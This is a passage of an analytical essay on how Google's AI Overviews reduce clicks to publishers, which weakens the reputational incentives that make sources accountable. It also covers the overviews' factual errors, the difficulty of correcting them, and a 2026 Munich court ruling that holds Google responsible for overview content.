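In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of searches with a summary. Searches that trigger summaries differ from others, so some of the gap might have existed even without the summaries.

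Better evidence comes from a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, in which AI overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. Another study they cite estimated that visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15%.

These losses weaken the incentive that makes a publisher's name good evidence. For the hypothetical health publisher, skipping the checks was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 15%. If its extra income falls by 38% along with its clicks, its reputation is worth 1.24 million euros instead of 2 million, and the threshold rises to 24%. In the study by Xu and colleagues, at least half of the pages that overviews cited carried advertising, so many publishers' income depends directly on visits.

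Publishers' mistakes may also be less likely to be exposed. A reader who never opens the page cannot notice its mistakes, and if the overview misleads her, she probably won't remember which of three small links appeared beside the sentence. She probably won't remember a publisher that got it right either. The subscribers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung came back to a paper they already knew, but someone who has seen the hospital only as an icon has no reason to look for it next time.

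Many accountable publishers have reacted by withdrawing their pages from AI systems. Website owners can block Google-Extended, which keeps their pages out of Gemini's training and its cited sources. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that block Google-Extended, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. Blocking does not keep pages out of overviews, but overviews also cited the sites that block it less often than ordinary search did, for reasons the study could not establish. These withdrawals leave more room for less reliable sites, since research cited by Allaham and Diakopoulos found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do.

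### Can the answering company take the publisher's place?

The most hopeful view is that readers will trust the company that answers. Google and OpenAI are easy to identify, could hardly replace their names, and have far more to lose than any newspaper. Readers of *The Economist* do without bylines because the paper takes responsibility for everything in it. On this view, a patient doesn't need the hospital's name because Google takes responsibility for the AI overview. This might improve on trusting individual sources, since a company that finds a fault in its system can correct millions of answers at once.

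Google's record on corrections partly supports the reply. In May 2024, soon after overviews launched in the United States, one suggested adding glue to pizza, apparently based on a joke on Reddit. Google (2024) acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" but said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. According to 9to5Google, the company then limited the use of satire and of user-generated content that could mislead, and restricted when overviews appear for health questions.

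Embarrassment brought a quick correction there because anyone could see that the advice was absurd. It has been less effective since. In December 2025 an overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. Grossman and colleagues traced the mistake to a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, the only cited source that made the claim. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that an overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food, which specialists called the opposite of the right advice. Google later removed overviews for some searches about liver tests that the newspaper had also criticised. Journalists and medical charities had to find these medical errors because an ordinary patient would have believed them.

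Correcting an AI answer is also different from correcting an article, where a newspaper can add a note that returning readers will see. Southern points out that the same query can produce different summaries at different times, so it is hard to verify what someone saw. When Grossman and colleagues ran identical searches twice at the same moment, the overlap between the two sets of sources was 0.66 for overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. A wrong overview may disappear without anyone correcting it, and the people who read it will not hear about the mistake.

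The scale also rules out the kind of responsibility that editors take. If a company gave 100 million health answers a day (an invented figure) and a pharmacist needed two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 400,000 pharmacists working eight hours a day. The company can usefully take responsibility for its average accuracy, but nobody there can take responsibility for the paragraph a patient read. Its reputation also depends on that average, and on the few errors that become news. As long as most people keep using the service after reading about those errors, any single wrong answer does the company almost no harm.

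Google has not fully accepted the role of accountable source either. Southern reads its reaction to The Guardian as a sign that the company expects overviews to be judged like other search features. A search engine lists other people's pages and leaves readers to assess them. If overviews work the same way, the publishers are still the accountable sources, and readers need to see and visit their pages. If Google is instead the accountable source, it should answer for an overview as a newspaper does for an article.

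The Regional Court Munich I took the second view on 28 May 2026, when it granted an interim injunction against Google over overviews that linked two local publishers to scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the text had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription traps under changing names. According to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies.

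German courts had long shielded search engines from direct liability for the pages they list. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for not extending this protection to overviews: overviews use their own words, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Xu and colleagues' findings are consistent with the second reason, since 7% of the claims in overviews appeared in none of the cited pages they could read. Google faces fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

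The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that people can "dig deeper and verify". Pew's figures also count against the argument, because hardly anyone clicked on the links in the summaries. But the ruling is an interim decision by a regional court, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

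Like defamation law in general, the ruling protects the people and companies that an overview describes. A patient who never saw the hospital's warning about weak kidneys would probably have as little legal recourse against Google as readers have against most publishers. She would also have to prove what the overview contained on the day she searched, and a new search may well produce a different one.
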